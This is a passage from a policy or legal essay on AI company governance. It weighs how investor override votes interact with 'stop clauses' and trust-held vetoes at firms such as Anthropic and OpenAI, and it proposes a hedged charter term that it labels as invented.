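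The paper leaves out Patagonia and Bosch because they have no outside investors, and Hershey and Novo Nordisk because the foundations or trusts that control them depend on the companies' profits. These exclusions are reasonable, but they leave almost nothing to compare. Ben & Jerry's is also a slightly awkward fit. Its listed social priorities included sustainable farming and opposition to growth hormones in milk, and Fried and Reiter argue that the 2021 decision fell outside those priorities. If so, the directors caused trouble by departing from their mission, which is a different problem from having a dangerous mission. Fried disclosed that he had been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

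More importantly, the cases don't closely resemble a stop clause. Ben & Jerry's directors could decide what a broad social mission required, and OpenAI's could dismiss the chief executive. The holder of the Class M share can only block changes to one clause, under a trust agreement that can state exactly when it should do so. Much of Fried and Reiter's argument depends on the mission being open-ended, so it applies more to Anthropic's Trust than to a narrow veto.

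Even a narrow veto leaves some of the risk, since it could stop a developer while its rivals continue. Fried and Reiter point out that competitors would rush to take up whatever a guarded company abandoned, and that its engineers could take their projects elsewhere. Investors would lose money, and the public might get a similar model from a less careful company. An override would let investors end such a stop, but they would have the same financial reason to end a stop that was protecting the public.

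### Why an override is most dangerous during a stop

A stop clause costs investors the most when it applies, so an override is most likely to succeed in the situation the company adopted the clause to address.

Suppose the clause forbids the release of a model that the evaluator has found dangerous. The company's stock is worth $1 trillion, and releasing the model would add $200 billion if nothing went wrong. There is a 1% chance of an accident that does $50 trillion of damage, including wiping out the stock's value. The stockholders' average gain from release is 0.99 × $200 billion − 0.01 × $1 trillion, or $188 billion. For everyone together, including the stockholders, the average result is a loss of $302 billion. Stockholders who care only about the value of this stock would vote to override, even if they accepted the evaluator's estimate.

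Some investors would think differently, such as a pension fund that owns a slice of the whole stock market and would also lose money on its other holdings in an accident. Fried and Reiter expect that a supermajority would not use an override if humanity were really at risk, and that fear of public criticism or government intervention would restrain investors who wanted to. This argument is persuasive when everyone can see the danger, but much less so for a disputed 1% risk, and an evaluator will probably have to make its finding before the danger is obvious.

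The size of the required vote is also a poor guide to who can deliver it. In a May 2024 post on AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman noted that a few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might hold much of Anthropic's stock and easily reach a supermajority. Those two now hold nonvoting shares, but an 85% vote may still require thousands of independent investors at one company and five people at another. If Mowshowitz is right about Anthropic's new structure, what the founders and employees want matters most there.

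Stein-Perlman also argued that the threat of an override alone could deter the Trust from acting against stockholders' interests. Fried describes the same effect as the override's main benefit. Which of them is right depends on what the trustees would otherwise have done. The threat discourages justified decisions as well as reckless ones, and outsiders would not see either effect. For example, a trustee might agree to weaken a stop clause before any vote, and the company could then truthfully say that investors had never used their override.

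The need for cash may also create this pressure. *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026) interviews Harvard Law School professor Roberto Tallarita about what would make a safety commitment durable when it conflicts with profit. In a 2023 article that Fried and Reiter cite, Tallarita argued that the need for huge cash investments meant even creative structures would "struggle to tame the profit motive". If he is right, removing the override would help less than keeping enough cash to refuse an investor's demands. But his argument also suggests that guardians are more likely to be too weak than too strong, so it would be odd to weaken them further with an override.

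### When a clause needs a way out

The best argument for an override is that the clause may be defective. Under the specimen stop clause, for example, if the evaluator closed down during a stop and the charter provided no way to replace it, the company could never resume, however safe its model became.

A reasonable veto holder can fix this by consenting to an amendment, so the override matters only if the holder is unreasonable. A trustee might read a narrow purpose so literally that it refuses every change, or it might come under a rival's influence. The holder might also demand something in return for its consent. This is a realistic concern, because Ben & Jerry's directors used their position to obtain payments for causes they favored.

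In each of these cases, however, the problem is the holder, so a charter could let stockholders replace the holder without letting them delete the clause. For example, stockholders could, by a 75% vote, require the independent Appointing Body in the specimen Class M terms to name a new trustee, but only if the old one had ignored requests, profited from its position or acted outside its purpose. Because the Appointing Body would choose the successor, stockholders could not simply install someone who agreed with them.

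A practical argument also favors offering investors more than this. Fried and Reiter predict that few companies will choose guardians whom investors cannot remove, and Gioino notes that neither Sutskever nor Mira Murati, another former OpenAI executive, gave their new companies guardians. A veto with an override would protect the public better than no veto. But investors often buy stock that gives them little say. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in America in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Unequal votes usually leave control with founders who want the stock to rise. Because a trustee with no stake may not care if it falls, investors could reasonably demand more protection against a trustee.

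### Designs between an absolute veto and a simple override

A company can limit when and how investors may use an override. The table compares several designs, assuming that holders of 88% of the votes want to remove the clause and the board agrees. In the middle column, the evaluator has just ordered a stop that investors consider unnecessary. In the last column, the evaluator has closed during a stop and the veto holder refuses to accept a replacement evaluator.

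| Design | Investors dispute a stop | Evaluator has closed during a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute veto | Clause stays | Company cannot resume |
| Override by 85% | Investors delete the clause at once | Investors delete the clause at once |
| Override whose threshold has risen to 90% | Clause stays | Company cannot resume |
| Override by 85% after a one-year wait | Investors delete the clause after a year | Investors delete the clause after a year |
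| Override by 85%, but never during a stop | Clause stays | Company cannot resume |
| Override by 85% with employees' consent | Employees decide | Employees decide |
| Override by 85%, only on a date every five years | Clause stays until the next date | Company cannot resume until the next date |
| Power to replace the holder for misconduct | Clause stays unless the holder has misbehaved | New holder can accept a new evaluator |

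Anthropic chose a threshold that rises over time. Morley and colleagues explained that the company would gain experience with the Trust and would need a firmer commitment as its technology became more powerful. This makes sense for a new institution that might have early faults, but it gives investors a reason to act before the threshold rises. A higher percentage also adds little protection if a few allied holders own nearly all the votes.

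A waiting period helps prevent investors from deleting the clause in a panic. OpenAI's crisis lasted five days, and even a one-month wait would have given everyone time to learn why the board had acted. A determined majority can still delete the clause after the wait, though a year is a long time in AI and rivals might catch up in the meantime. A new investor also has less reason to demand deletion, because the company cannot promise it by the closing date. But the wait can hurt a company that is nearly out of cash and has only one offer, since it may fail before the year ends.

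Public notice takes little effort and strengthens the other protections. Fried and Reiter rely on public criticism to restrain investors, but the public can only criticize a vote in time if it knows about it. The charter they studied gave Anthropic's Trust five days' notice of certain major transactions, which is too short for much outside scrutiny. A company could publish the proposed deletion, its reasons and the evaluator's latest finding 90 days before the vote. Stein-Perlman asked Anthropic to commit to announcing any change to the Trust.

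Requiring employees' consent is riskier. Employees know the technology and may have joined because of the clause, but they may also side with management, as OpenAI's did in 2023. A vote of disinterested stockholders has a similar weakness, because nearly every stockholder gains if deleting the clause raises the share price. A charter could at least exclude from the vote the investor demanding the deletion, and any suppliers and customers who would profit from the model's release. That would stop a new investor from buying stock and immediately voting to remove the clause.

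If the veto has a renewal date, what happens by default matters more than how often the date comes. Investors who don't vote help to end the veto if it lapses unless holders of 80% of the votes renew it, but they help to preserve it if it continues unless holders of 80% vote to end it, just as absent voters have preserved AbbVie's supermajority rule. A company could also plan around a fixed date by delaying a dangerous training run until shortly afterward, although a five-year delay would be expensive.

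These limits work better in combination. A company that had to offer investors an override could add an invented term like this to Class M when it creates the stock:

> The Corporation may amend the Stop Clause without the Class M holder's consent if holders of at least 90% of the voting power of all outstanding stock approve the amendment at two meetings at least twelve months apart. The Corporation shall publish the amendment and its reasons at least 90 days before each meeting. The approval has no effect if the Stop Clause requires the Corporation to stop at any time between the first publication and the second meeting.

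Investors would have to begin about fifteen months before they wanted the clause removed, and a stop during that time would cancel their votes. They could still remove a clause that had become pointless, as long as it was not in force. This term would not help if the evaluator closed during a stop, so the charter would also need to include a power to replace an unreasonable veto holder.

Its main weakness is that investors might start the process as a precaution, long before any model was dangerous, when deletion would look harmless and attract little attention. The evaluator's timing also matters a great deal because of the last sentence of the term. A company that expected an unfavorable finding could withhold test results until after the second meeting. The charter should therefore give the evaluator full access throughout the fifteen months and treat a refusal of access as a stop.
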